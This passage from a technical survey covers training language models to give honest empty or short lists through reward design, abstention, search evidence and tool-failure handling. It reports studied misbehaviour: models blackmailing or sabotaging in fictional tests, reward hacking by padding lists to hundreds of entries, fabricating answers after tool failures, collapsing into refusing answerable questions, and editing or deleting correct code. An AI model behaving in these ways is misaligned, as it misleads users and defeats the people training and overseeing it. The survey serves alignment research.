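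Lists from a closed source need neither kind of label, because the answer key shows which lists are empty. The developer can choose the share of "none" examples and ensure that "none" is correct in each. Measuring how often the untrained assistant already answers "none" correctly is also useful, because if it does so regularly, reinforcement learning may not need much supervised training first.

### Does the lesson carry over to other lists?

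Results on a different bad habit give reason to doubt that training an assistant on emails will also stop it from padding lists of drugs, receipts and research papers.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on these test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

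Kutasov and colleagues got better results from very different data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the replies was crucial. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its written principles better, the misconduct rate was 19%.

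Blackmail is very different from listing requests, and Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the target cases is sensible for narrow problems, which may include padding. But Usman found that a model could acknowledge missing evidence in one type of document and invent it in another, so a developer shouldn't assume that a fix for emails will work for other documents. The results also suggest that a target reply should briefly say why a near match doesn't count, as the reply to Dana's email does. A developer might also adapt the advice data to lists by having a user show the assistant a padded list and ask what is wrong with it, though no one seems to have tried this.

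Zhou and colleagues provide closer evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the easier half of their questions about dates, with "No Answer" as the target when a question had no answer. They then tested the model on SQuAD 2.0, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a passage). They had removed the right option from 12% of the MMLU and HellaSwag questions.

| Test | Unanswerable questions | Correct "No Answer", before and after | False "No Answer", before and after |
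|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1,531 | 193 → 1,062 | 19 → 330 |
| MMLU | about 240 | 17 → 42 | 60 → 92 |
| HellaSwag | 240 | 7 → 33 | 44 → 134 |

The training carried over best to SQuAD, which, like the training data, gives the model a text to check. But the model also wrongly declined to answer 330 of the 1,469 SQuAD questions that had answers, up from 19. On the other two tests, training added more false "No Answer" replies than correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B recognised only 11 of the unanswerable SQuAD questions, down from 1,266 before any training.

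Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is hard to transfer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues had called it a "meta-skill" because training a model on five datasets improved how well it ranked its answers by confidence on a sixth. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports some transfer to a subject its model was not trained on. None of these studies tested whether a model that learned to return an empty list for one kind of item would do so for another.

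A developer can test whether the skill carries over to new kinds of list by keeping some kinds out of the training. For example, the training set could cover requests, deadlines and spelling errors, while the test includes twins made from receipts and clinical case reports. If training makes the assistant answer "none" more often for only the empty twin in each pair, the skill has carried over.

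## Rewarding short and empty lists in reinforcement learning

With a checked answer key, a program can score each list, so reinforcement learning doesn't need a learned reward model, which may favour lists that look full. The scoring rules still need care, because models have learned to write lists of hundreds of entries under some plausible rules and to decline almost everything under others.

### Eight replies to one empty email

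Most of the studies below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to the same request, often eight, and a program or a judge scores each one. In the simplest version, a reply's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose an assistant writes eight replies to Dana's budget email, which contains no requests. Three say "none" and earn 1 point, and five list something and earn 0. The average is 0.375, so each "none" has an advantage of +0.625 and each padded list has an advantage of −0.375.

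If all eight replies list something, they all score 0, every advantage is 0, and the assistant learns nothing from the email. An assistant that answers "none" 10% of the time will do so at least once in 57% of groups of eight. At a rate of 1%, only 8% of groups will include a "none". Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the general pattern. If a share *h* of the replies say "none", and "none" scores *d* points more than a list on average, the expected push towards "none" from *n* replies is

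(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × d.

With eight replies and a gap of one point, this value is 1.75 when *h* is 50% and 0.07 when *h* is 1%. Supervised examples can raise *h* before reinforcement learning begins.

A penalty for each false entry lets the assistant learn even when every reply is wrong. Suppose the eight lists contain 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 false entries, and each list loses 1 point per false entry. The average score is −2.625, so a list with one false entry has an advantage of +1.625 and the list with five has an advantage of −2.375. Training then favours shorter lists, although an assistant that never tries "none" could learn to always return one false entry.

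Training can make short padded lists more likely even when some replies are right. If three replies say "none" and earn 1 point each, while five others lose a point per false entry and have 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 of them, the average score is −1.125. The lists with one false entry then have an advantage of +0.125, so they become slightly more likely. This should stop as the longest lists become rarer and the average rises above −1.

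Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the first example, this changes +0.625 and −0.375 to +1.29 and −0.77, which matters little. But the division can greatly distort a penalty.

### When extra entries cost nothing

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer medical questions with a ranked list, since doctors usually consider several possible diagnoses. In the simplest version of the reward, a list got full marks for correctness if it included the question's one reference answer, at any position and however many other entries it had.

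Four of the six models trained this way wrote lists averaging more than 770 entries. The researchers then tried a length penalty, which took away 30% of a list's marks for each entry after the first, so a list of four kept 10% and a list of five or more got none. The table shows the four models they trained both with and without the penalty. An AI judge decided whether each list contained the right answer.

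| Model | Entries per list: before training → without penalty → with penalty | Lists with the right answer: before training → without penalty → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1 → 808 → 1.4 | 38.7% → 59.8% → 26.7% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 3.1 → 831 → 1.4 | 28.6% → 57.0% → 26.9% |
| m1 7B | 13.4 → 773 → 1.2 | 50.0% → 66.3% → 33.2% |
| AlphaMed 7B | 2.6 → 4.8 → 1.3 | 19.3% → 57.3% → 33.6% |

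In the three models with very long lists, the right answer came between fourth and eighth place on average when the list included it. The hundreds of entries after it did not change the reward. The researchers suggest that the models repeated themselves and became less likely to end the list.

Giving more reward when the right answer ranked higher did not reliably keep lists short. A second reward function gave full reward if the right answer came first, half if it came second and a third if it came third. It still did not penalize entries after the right answer, and three of the six models averaged over 700 entries per list.

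The problem could also appear after a small change. Qwen2.5 7B wrote lists of about six entries under the simplest reward. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason first, along with the reward for following it, the average rose to 615 entries. A developer whose first run goes well should check list lengths again after any change to the prompt.

Rewards for a single answer have a similar loophole. In another experiment, the program gave full marks if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the reply, and the model learned to put several answers in the space meant for one.

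The length penalty shortened the lists, but three of the four models then found the right answer less often than before training. One reason is that a second guess was worth adding only if it was at least 3/7 as likely as the first to be the reference answer. Even a milder penalty of 10% per entry, combined with the position-based reward, cut Qwen2.5 7B's average list from 4.7 entries to 1.5 and its accuracy from 55.0% to 36.0%.

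This penalty would not suit the mailbox, because it applies equally to true and false entries. A correct list of five requests would score 0 at the 30% rate. For an email with no requests, a reply of any length would score 0, because the penalty only reduces marks earned for a right answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues did not face this second problem, since all their questions had answers. Deducting marks for each false entry avoids both problems.

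They also found that mixing multiple-choice questions into the training kept the average list to between five and ten entries. This may be a useful safeguard, but it doesn't penalize false entries.

### Rewards for declining to answer

Researchers have tested penalties for wrong answers mostly on questions with a single answer. TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the error penalty with λ set to 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

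*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, a supervised method, on six sets of questions from AbstentionBench, using abstention F1, which combines the precision and recall of a model's refusals. TruthRL scored higher on five of the six sets with Llama 3.1 8B, but on only two with Qwen3 8B. Its advantage over supervised training therefore seems to depend on the model.

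Their own method changes the advantage of "I don't know" replies according to how hard the question seems. Let p̂ be the share of attempted answers that are right. After the usual GRPO calculation, training adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each "I don't know" reply. If one of four attempts is right, p̂ is 1/4 and the advantage rises by 0.5, while if three of four are right, it falls by 0.5.

When Pan and colleagues put this bonus in the reward instead, it raised the group's average on hard questions, which reduced the advantage of right answers. Accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and abstention F1 was only 0.15 higher. Adding the bonus afterwards avoids raising the group's average.

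The gains were small and mixed. With Llama, the method had a higher abstention F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 question sets. On the six main sets, the difference ranged from −1.3 to +2.1 points with Llama and from −5.9 to +1.1 with Qwen. Each result came from a single training run, so some differences may be due to chance. On three of the six sets, over a fifth of Llama's refusals with either method were to questions that had answers.

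Like R-Tuning, the method treats low accuracy as a reason to decline, which suits lists from memory but not an email supplied in full.

The reward in *Abstain-R1* fits an empty list better because it depends on whether the question has an answer. The researchers first gave Qwen2.5-3B supervised examples and then trained it with GRPO on a set of maths problems, about 30% of which could not be solved from the information given. Besides a point for correct formatting, the replies earned the following:

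- **Problems with an answer:** 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".
- **Problems without an answer:** 0.3 for "I don't know", another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing, and 0 for attempting an answer.

The table shows the effect of changing the penalty for a false "I don't know", along with three other versions. The test questions covered maths and several other subjects.

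| Version | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined and explained why correctly | Falsely declined answerable questions | Right answers to answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Supervised examples only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| False "I don't know" costs 0 | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| False "I don't know" costs 0.5 | 63.9% | 50.4% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
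| False "I don't know" costs 1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Without a penalty for false refusals, the model declined over a third of the questions it should have answered. With a penalty of 1, false refusals were only slightly more common than in the original model. But the last row suggests that training on unanswerable questions did more harm than this small increase indicates. A model that never trained on them almost never wrongly declined a question, and it answered about ten percentage points more of the answerable questions correctly.

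The reward sets a high threshold for declining to answer. Suppose a model would get half of the answerable questions right. If its explanation is likely to be correct, "I don't know" has a higher expected reward than attempting an answer only when the model's estimated probability that the question has no answer is above 60%. If the explanation is likely to be wrong, that probability must be above 83%. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent for list requests, which would give part of the reward for "none" and the rest for correctly explaining why the nearest match doesn't count.

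### How penalties can teach a model to refuse everything

Che and colleagues explain how an error penalty can push a model towards refusing everything. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gaining 1 point for each of 30 right answers and losing 1 point for each of 70 wrong ones. Its average score is −0.4. Declining every question would raise the average to 0, while answering only the 30 it gets right would raise it to 0.3. If the model uses much the same internal signal to decide whether to answer any question, the penalties for the 70 wrong answers will also make it less willing to answer the other 30. Its average score rises as it moves towards refusing everything, so training appears to be going well.

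The model can then get stuck. If it answers with probability *a*, the push from the reward is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is one half but about 0.0001 when *a* is 0.0001. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model may not pull it back, because Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull shrinks by the same factor.

They tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training set mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

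A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed near 100%. The penalties on the hard questions had therefore caused the refusals on the easy ones.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed by step 10. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but this was a single run, and few developers would train for that long.

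Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel out λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose seven of eight replies decline and score 0, and one gives a wrong answer and scores −λ. The wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 9. If that answer is right instead, its advantage is +2.65. When answers are this rare, every value of λ therefore has the same effect as λ = 1. With λ at 4.5, a model should answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but training encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

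In the mailbox, if seven of eight replies to an email with nothing to list are "none" and the eighth lists false entries, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it has one false entry or ten. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the difference between one and ten, but emails with long lists then produce larger advantages and influence training more.

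Che and colleagues note that two methods with error penalties, TruthRL and the one tested by Pan and colleagues, avoided collapse. Both set λ to 1, so the division did not change the effective penalty. Collapse requires that answering every question scores worse on average than answering none, and their training data may have included enough questions that the models could answer to prevent this.

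Lists could easily meet that condition. At the rates Barali and Paudel measured when no count was stated, an assistant would list about 91 of the mailbox's 110 requests, along with about 240 false entries. Answering "none" to every email would then score higher for any λ above about 0.38.

But an assistant that writes lists can do more than answer or decline. It can drop false entries one at a time, and its score improves with each one it drops. This may make collapse less likely than in the trivia experiment, where the model's first word committed it to answering or refusing, but nobody seems to have tested this.

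### How large the penalty can be

Bottman and Oblomkov found a simple way to estimate when a penalty is too large. If a model is right with probability *p* when it answers, answering pays on average when

λ < p/(1 − p).

In a test of the rule on school maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the limit was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

| λ | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems answered after 100 steps |
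|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 98% |
| 0.59 | 37% | 99% and 97% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at most 1% (two runs) |

The model kept answering when λ was 2.93, although that was above the limit. Training had also made it better at maths, and its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. When λ was 9.38, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering. It then declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the model's improvement and its growing tendency to decline.

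The penalty did not make the model decline exactly the problems it was likely to get wrong. When λ was below the limit, the model still answered most problems on which its chance of being right was so low that declining had a higher expected reward. When λ was 2.93, it declined 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, and 1% of the rest. Whether it declined depended at least as much on its overall accuracy as on the difficulty of each problem.

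Their experiments on computer code are more similar to the mailbox example. A model had to decide whether a short program was correct or contained a bug. If it reported a bug, it had to give an input that made the program fail, and a checker could confirm the failure. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even when the program had a bug. A bug report earned a different amount, but only if its input made the program fail. Calling a program correct is like answering "none", and calling it buggy is like listing a request.

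The table shows the results for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with different rewards for a confirmed bug. The first column gives the average reward for a bug report on a buggy program, divided by the reward for "correct".

| Relative reward for reporting a bug | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
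| 3 | 93% | 45% |

When the reward for reporting a bug was too small, the model stopped reporting bugs, and when it was too large, the model reported bugs in correct programs. In another run, the model was trained only on buggy programs, and after 30 steps it called every correct program buggy. An assistant trained only on emails that contain requests could similarly list requests for emails that have none.

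The comparison has limits, because this reward deliberately favored answering "correct" on buggy programs, while a reward based on an answer key can give no credit for a false "none". Each setting was also run only once. Still, the results suggest that what a model learns from one kind of document carries over to the other, so a developer should measure performance on both throughout training.

Bottman and Oblomkov also propose starting with a generous reward for attempts and making it stricter once the model has improved. On logic puzzles, three runs that followed this schedule kept giving the honest answer on at least 67% of the relevant puzzles. Three runs that began with the stricter reward fell to between 4% and 15%, then partly recovered. They did not test the schedule on refusals or lists. For the mailbox, it would mean starting with a small λ and raising it as the assistant learns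 to tell requests from near misses.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues suggest removing the option to decline during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence *c*, a number between 0 and 1. After training, the developer shows the answer only when *c* is above the threshold λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the chosen penalty. The threshold can differ between users without retraining, so a lawyer who wants every possible deadline and a manager who wants a short to-do list could use the same model.

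The reward for each answer is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the *Brier score*, encourages an honest report. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it reports 30%, but 0.57 if it reports 90%.

Without the first term, the model could earn more reward by answering badly and admitting it. An honest report would earn 0.79 on average when the answer has a 30% chance of being right, but 0.91 when it has a 10% chance. Setting α to 2 changes these averages to 1.39 and 1.11, so the better answer earns more. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 removes the incentive to answer badly.

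The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved with the same mixture of questions that caused the collapse. The share of questions with a confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy.

In these experiments, the researchers trained a simple program to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, rather than using confidence the model expressed in words. They cite a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, which found that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. A developer who asks an assistant to write a confidence level such as "80% sure" after each entry may therefore get worse results. The proof assumes that a program checks the answers. An AI judge that gives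 credit for hedged wording would weaken the incentive to be honest.

Lists create another loophole. If every entry earned this reward separately, an assistant could add an absurd entry with a confidence of 0 and earn 1 point, because that confidence is exactly right for a false entry. It could repeat this hundreds of times, much as the medical models did.

One possible solution is to set the candidates in advance. The assistant could report the chance that each sentence of an email contains a request, and the program would score every sentence. The assistant then couldn't control how many entries it is scored on. This would be slow for long documents, and it wouldn't suit lists written from memory, which have no fixed candidates.

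Even accurate confidence reports on each sentence don't show whether "none" is justified. Suppose an email has three doubtful sentences, each with an independent 20% chance of being a request. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant lists none of them, but the chance that the email contains no requests is only 0.8³, or about 51%. The assistant would also need to report its confidence in the empty list, and the developer could require high confidence before showing an unqualified "none".

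### A reward for the mailbox

For an assistant that writes ordinary lists, the pieces above suggest the following reward:

- 1 point for each true entry
- −λ for each false or repeated entry
- *b* points for "none" when the email contains no requests
- −b/λ for "none" when it contains at least one

On its own, the bonus would raise the threshold for listing a single doubtful sentence. The last rule offsets this with a penalty of b/λ, which restores the threshold to λ/(1 + λ).

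With λ and *b* both set to 1, a reply to an email with no requests would earn 1 for "none", −1 for one false entry and −3 for three. For Alan's email, the correct list would earn 1 and "none" would earn −1. Listing the request with two false entries would also earn −1, so a developer who thinks that reply is better than wrongly answering "none" should use a smaller λ.

A separate penalty for each missed item is possible but adds little. Subtracting μ points per missed item is the same as awarding 1 + μ points per true entry and subtracting a fixed amount for each email. GRPO removes that fixed amount when it subtracts the group's average. With λ at 1, raising μ from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold for adding an entry from 1/2 to 1/3. Setting λ to 1/2 with no penalty for missed items gives the same threshold.

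Nobody seems to have trained an assistant with this full combination. The table shows how far researchers have tested each part.

| Part | Closest test | Tested on lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Points for true entries | Taveekitworachai and colleagues rewarded lists that contained the reference answer | Yes, but on its own it led to hundreds of entries |
| Penalty for each false entry | TruthRL and Bottman and Oblomkov penalised wrong answers | No, single answers only |
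| Penalty for repeats | None in this form | No |
| Bonus for a correct "none" | *Abstain-R1* rewarded a correct "I don't know" | No, single answers only |
| Charge for a false empty | *Abstain-R1* penalised a false "I don't know" | No, single answers only |
| Subtracting the average without dividing | Che and colleagues compared it with the standard method | No, single answers only |
| Raising λ in stages | Bottman and Oblomkov used a similar schedule | No, logic puzzles only |

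Before training, the developer can check whether the first λ is too large by comparing the untrained assistant's score with that of an assistant that always answers "none". With λ and *b* both set to 1, always answering "none" earns 30 points for the empty emails and loses 70 for the others, for a total of −40. At Barali and Paudel's rates, the untrained assistant would earn about 91 points for true entries and 20 for correct "none" answers, but lose 240 for false entries. Its total would be about −129 before any deductions for false empties. This is lower than −40, so training would begin in the conditions that can lead to collapse.

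With λ at 0.5, the totals are about −9 for the untrained assistant and −110 for the one that always answers "none", so 0.5 is a safer starting value. The developer can repeat the calculation during training and raise λ once the assistant's total under the stricter penalty would still be well above the total for always answering "none".

The average reward can't be the only measure of progress, because it also rises during a collapse. Every few steps, the developer should run the assistant on a fixed set of twins and record how often it answers "none" for each half. If it starts answering "none" more often for both halves, λ is probably too large for the assistant's current ability. These checks need to start early, because the trivia models stopped answering within ten steps.

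## Deciding that nothing exists after a search

After searching the web, a database or a codebase, an assistant can say "there is none" only if the source includes everything that could answer the question. Otherwise, the honest report is "I found none".

Even a search of a complete source can miss something that exists. A text search of an entire codebase for `send_email` can prove that those characters never occur, but there may still be code that sends email, because a programmer may have named the function `notify`. A database query with a misspelt customer name returns no rows whether or not the customer has placed any orders.

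### What DeepSearchQA measures

DeepSearchQA, which Gupta and colleagues released in December 2025, tests whether research agents can compile complete answers from the web. It has 900 prompts in 17 fields. In one, the agent must list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The table shows how five of the ten systems did. The figures for missing items are calculated from the other three columns.

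| System | Every true item, nothing else | Every true item plus extras | Some true items missing | No true items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0% | 4.2% | 21.2% | 50.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 71.0% |

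The weaker models seem to add fewer extras only because they rarely found every true item. Among answers that contained every true item, 13% of the Gemini agent's had extras, compared with 21% of o3's, 15% of Opus's and 13% of Haiku's. Total padding was probably higher, since a list that adds a false item and omits a true one counts under missing items.

In Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, claiming that a single-answer prompt has no answer counts as fully incorrect. This is fair when an answer exists, but the benchmark doesn't seem to include prompts without one. The researchers mention no empty answer sets, and they instruct the AI judge to return no grade if the answer key is blank. An agent therefore never gains by answering "none".

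An assistant doesn't gain by admitting a failed lookup either. For a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held the data, said it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Its reply was honest but contained no true items. The Gemini agent searched elsewhere and got part of the answer.

Kaggle ran the evaluations and hosts a live leaderboard. The scores in the table predate current agents, so they are more useful for showing how agents fail than for choosing one.

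### What a fruitless search proves

Suppose a user asks whether any paper has tested an idea. There is a 50% chance that such a paper exists, and a search finds an existing paper 80% of the time. Out of 200 questions like this, 100 have a paper, and the search misses 20 of them. It also finds nothing for the other 100. So 20 of the 120 searches that found nothing, or about 17%, missed a paper that exists.

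A second, independent search would miss four of those 20 papers. That would leave 104 questions with no result, and a paper would exist for four of them, or 4%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

| Chance that an item exists | Chance that a search finds it if so | Still exists after one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |
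| 90% | 80% | 64% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 30% | 41% | 33% | 26% |

If an item seemed very likely to exist before the search, even two failed searches with a good tool aren't enough to conclude that it doesn't, and three failed searches with a poor tool are only weak evidence.

A developer can estimate how often a search finds an item that exists by searching in the same way for items known to exist. If the search finds 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. Starting from even odds, one failed search then leaves a chance of between 7% and 29% that the item exists. Known items may also be easier to find than obscure ones, which would make the 80% estimate too high.

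Repeated searches are seldom independent. Suppose the search engine's index leaves out 10% of existing papers, and each search finds eight in nine of the rest. A single search still finds 80% of existing papers, so one failure again leaves a 17% chance that the paper exists. But a second failure leaves a 10% chance instead of 4%, and no matter how many more searches fail, the chance can't fall below 9% unless one of them uses a different index.

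Research agents often repeat themselves. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) followed seven agents as they searched three document collections. As the searches went on, the agents retrieved fewer new documents and more that they had already seen. In one case, an agent took 23 rounds although the answer was available after eight.

Soudani and colleagues then added a controller that tracks, among other things, what share of the retrieved documents is new and how much of the question the evidence covers. It tells the agent to continue, change direction or stop. On one collection, it cut an average of 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by an average of 3%. But the collections all included supporting documents, so the experiment doesn't show when an agent can safely stop and return nothing. Even if a search returns only documents the agent has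 already seen, there may be relevant ones that the search engine failed to find.

Using several models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for security flaws in 265 real code changes. Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. If their errors had been independent, all eight would have missed about 0.05 flaws on average, but they all missed 23. Suppose a change has a 50% chance of containing such a flaw before the search. If all eight models find nothing, the chance is still about 8%, whereas with independent errors it would be 0.02%.

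### Sampling what nobody has read

If an archive is too large to read in full, a random sample can show that qualifying items are rare. The calculation is the same as for the empty test emails. If none of 300 sampled records qualify, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the records do. For a sample of *n* records with no hits, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

Lawyers use this check in document review, when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over its relevant documents. After people or software have sorted the documents, the lawyers read a random sample of those marked irrelevant. They call this an *elusion test*.

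Suppose lawyers have marked 100,000 documents irrelevant, and a sample of 300 of them contains nothing relevant. Up to about 1,000 relevant documents could still be in the pile. If the lawyers have already found 20,000 relevant documents, they have found at least about 95% of the total, which may be enough. But if they need to know whether one incriminating letter exists, the sample is almost useless, because it would include that letter only 0.3% of the time. They would have to read 95,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding it.

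The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reader recognises every qualifying record in it. The top 300 results of a keyword search are not a random sample, so they are weak evidence about records that use other words. If the reader notices only 80% of qualifying records, the limit rises from about 1% to 1.25%.

### When a tool returns nothing or fails

All these calculations assume that the search worked. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made a tool fail partway through. Each task had another route to the right answer. In 17.3% of the 2,100 runs with a failed tool, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

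In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues made the tool fail at the same point each time and varied only what it returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported, or no result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

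The empty result was misleading here because the data existed. By the researchers' definition, an agent that trusted the result and answered "none" was wrong.

Partial data caused the most trouble, and it is a particular danger for short lists. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An assistant listing overdue invoices could just as easily present the first half of the list as complete.

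Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced the rate of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. When the tool denied permission, the rate fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 40%, presumably because an agent that hasn't noticed a gap can't report it. A monitoring system that compared answers with the tool results cut the overall rate further, to 10.8%, but it also helped least with partial data. A simpler remedy is for the tool to return the total number of matches along with the matches.

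Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave similar evidence of how much the wording of a tool result matters. In tests mostly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, they asked for facts, such as an account balance, that the model could get only from a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted a reply as dishonest if the model asserted a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. On the 688 questions in their main analysis, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. The rate was 0% when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, the rate was 8.1% for an empty result and 45.3% for a value replaced by "[REDACTED]".

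The overall rate fell to 0.87% when a short addition to the prompt told the model to begin each reply with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Two other instructions told the model to check the result but did not name a failure status, and the rates with those were 4.5% and 6.5%.

There are two reasons not to copy this instruction unchanged into an assistant that makes lists. The test used only unusable tool results, so it couldn't measure how often the model would reject a good one. The instruction also tells the model to treat an empty result as a failure. That works for an account balance, but when a query for overdue invoices runs correctly and returns no rows, there may be no overdue invoices. An assistant that makes lists needs at least four statuses: matches found, no matches, incomplete results and failed lookup. Song's evidence tags make a similar distinction,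 though nobody seems to have tested such an instruction on list requests.

An agent may also work around a failure without mentioning it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, doesn't count this as honest when the failed tool was essential. The agent has to report the failure or mark which parts of its answer it couldn't verify.

### Reviewers of clean material

A review is a search for faults, and sometimes there are none. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave coding agents five correct code changes and told them to review each one and fix any problems. Each model completed 25 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five.

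In another 75 runs, Wynter told the agents to fix whatever an external checker had reported. The checker had reported nothing that needed fixing, and the agents left the code alone every time. The two groups had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the checker's effect. Wynter's company also sells the checker. Wynter suggests that agents take "fix any problems" as a sign that problems exist.

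Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested different instructions by giving agents 200 reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. Given only the bug report, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. When the instructions also said they could leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, unnecessary changes fell from 35% to about 20% for Sonnet and from about 40% to 12% for GPT-5.4 mini.

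The same instruction made the agents miss more real bugs. On 150 tasks where an earlier patch had not properly fixed the bug, Sonnet left the code unchanged 71% of the time when given only the bug report and 81% with the instruction. GPT-5.4 mini went from 77% to 94%. Even with only the bug report, both models left code unchanged more often when the bug remained than when it had been fixed. The two sets of tasks differed, but the models seem to have left code unchanged more out of habit than in response to what it contained.

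Asking for a verdict seems to produce fewer false alarms. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models judge whether 90 patches should pass or fail. The prompt told the models to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

| Clean material | Instruction | Unneeded changes or false alarms |
|---|---|---|
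| Five correct code changes (Wynter) | Review, and fix any problems | 64% to 100% |
| 200 bugs already fixed (Gloaguen and colleagues) | The bug report alone | 35% to 65% |
| The same 200 bugs | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 12% and 20% (two models) |
| 35 correct patches (Shen and colleagues) | Pass, or fail for a defect that matters | 6% to 20% |

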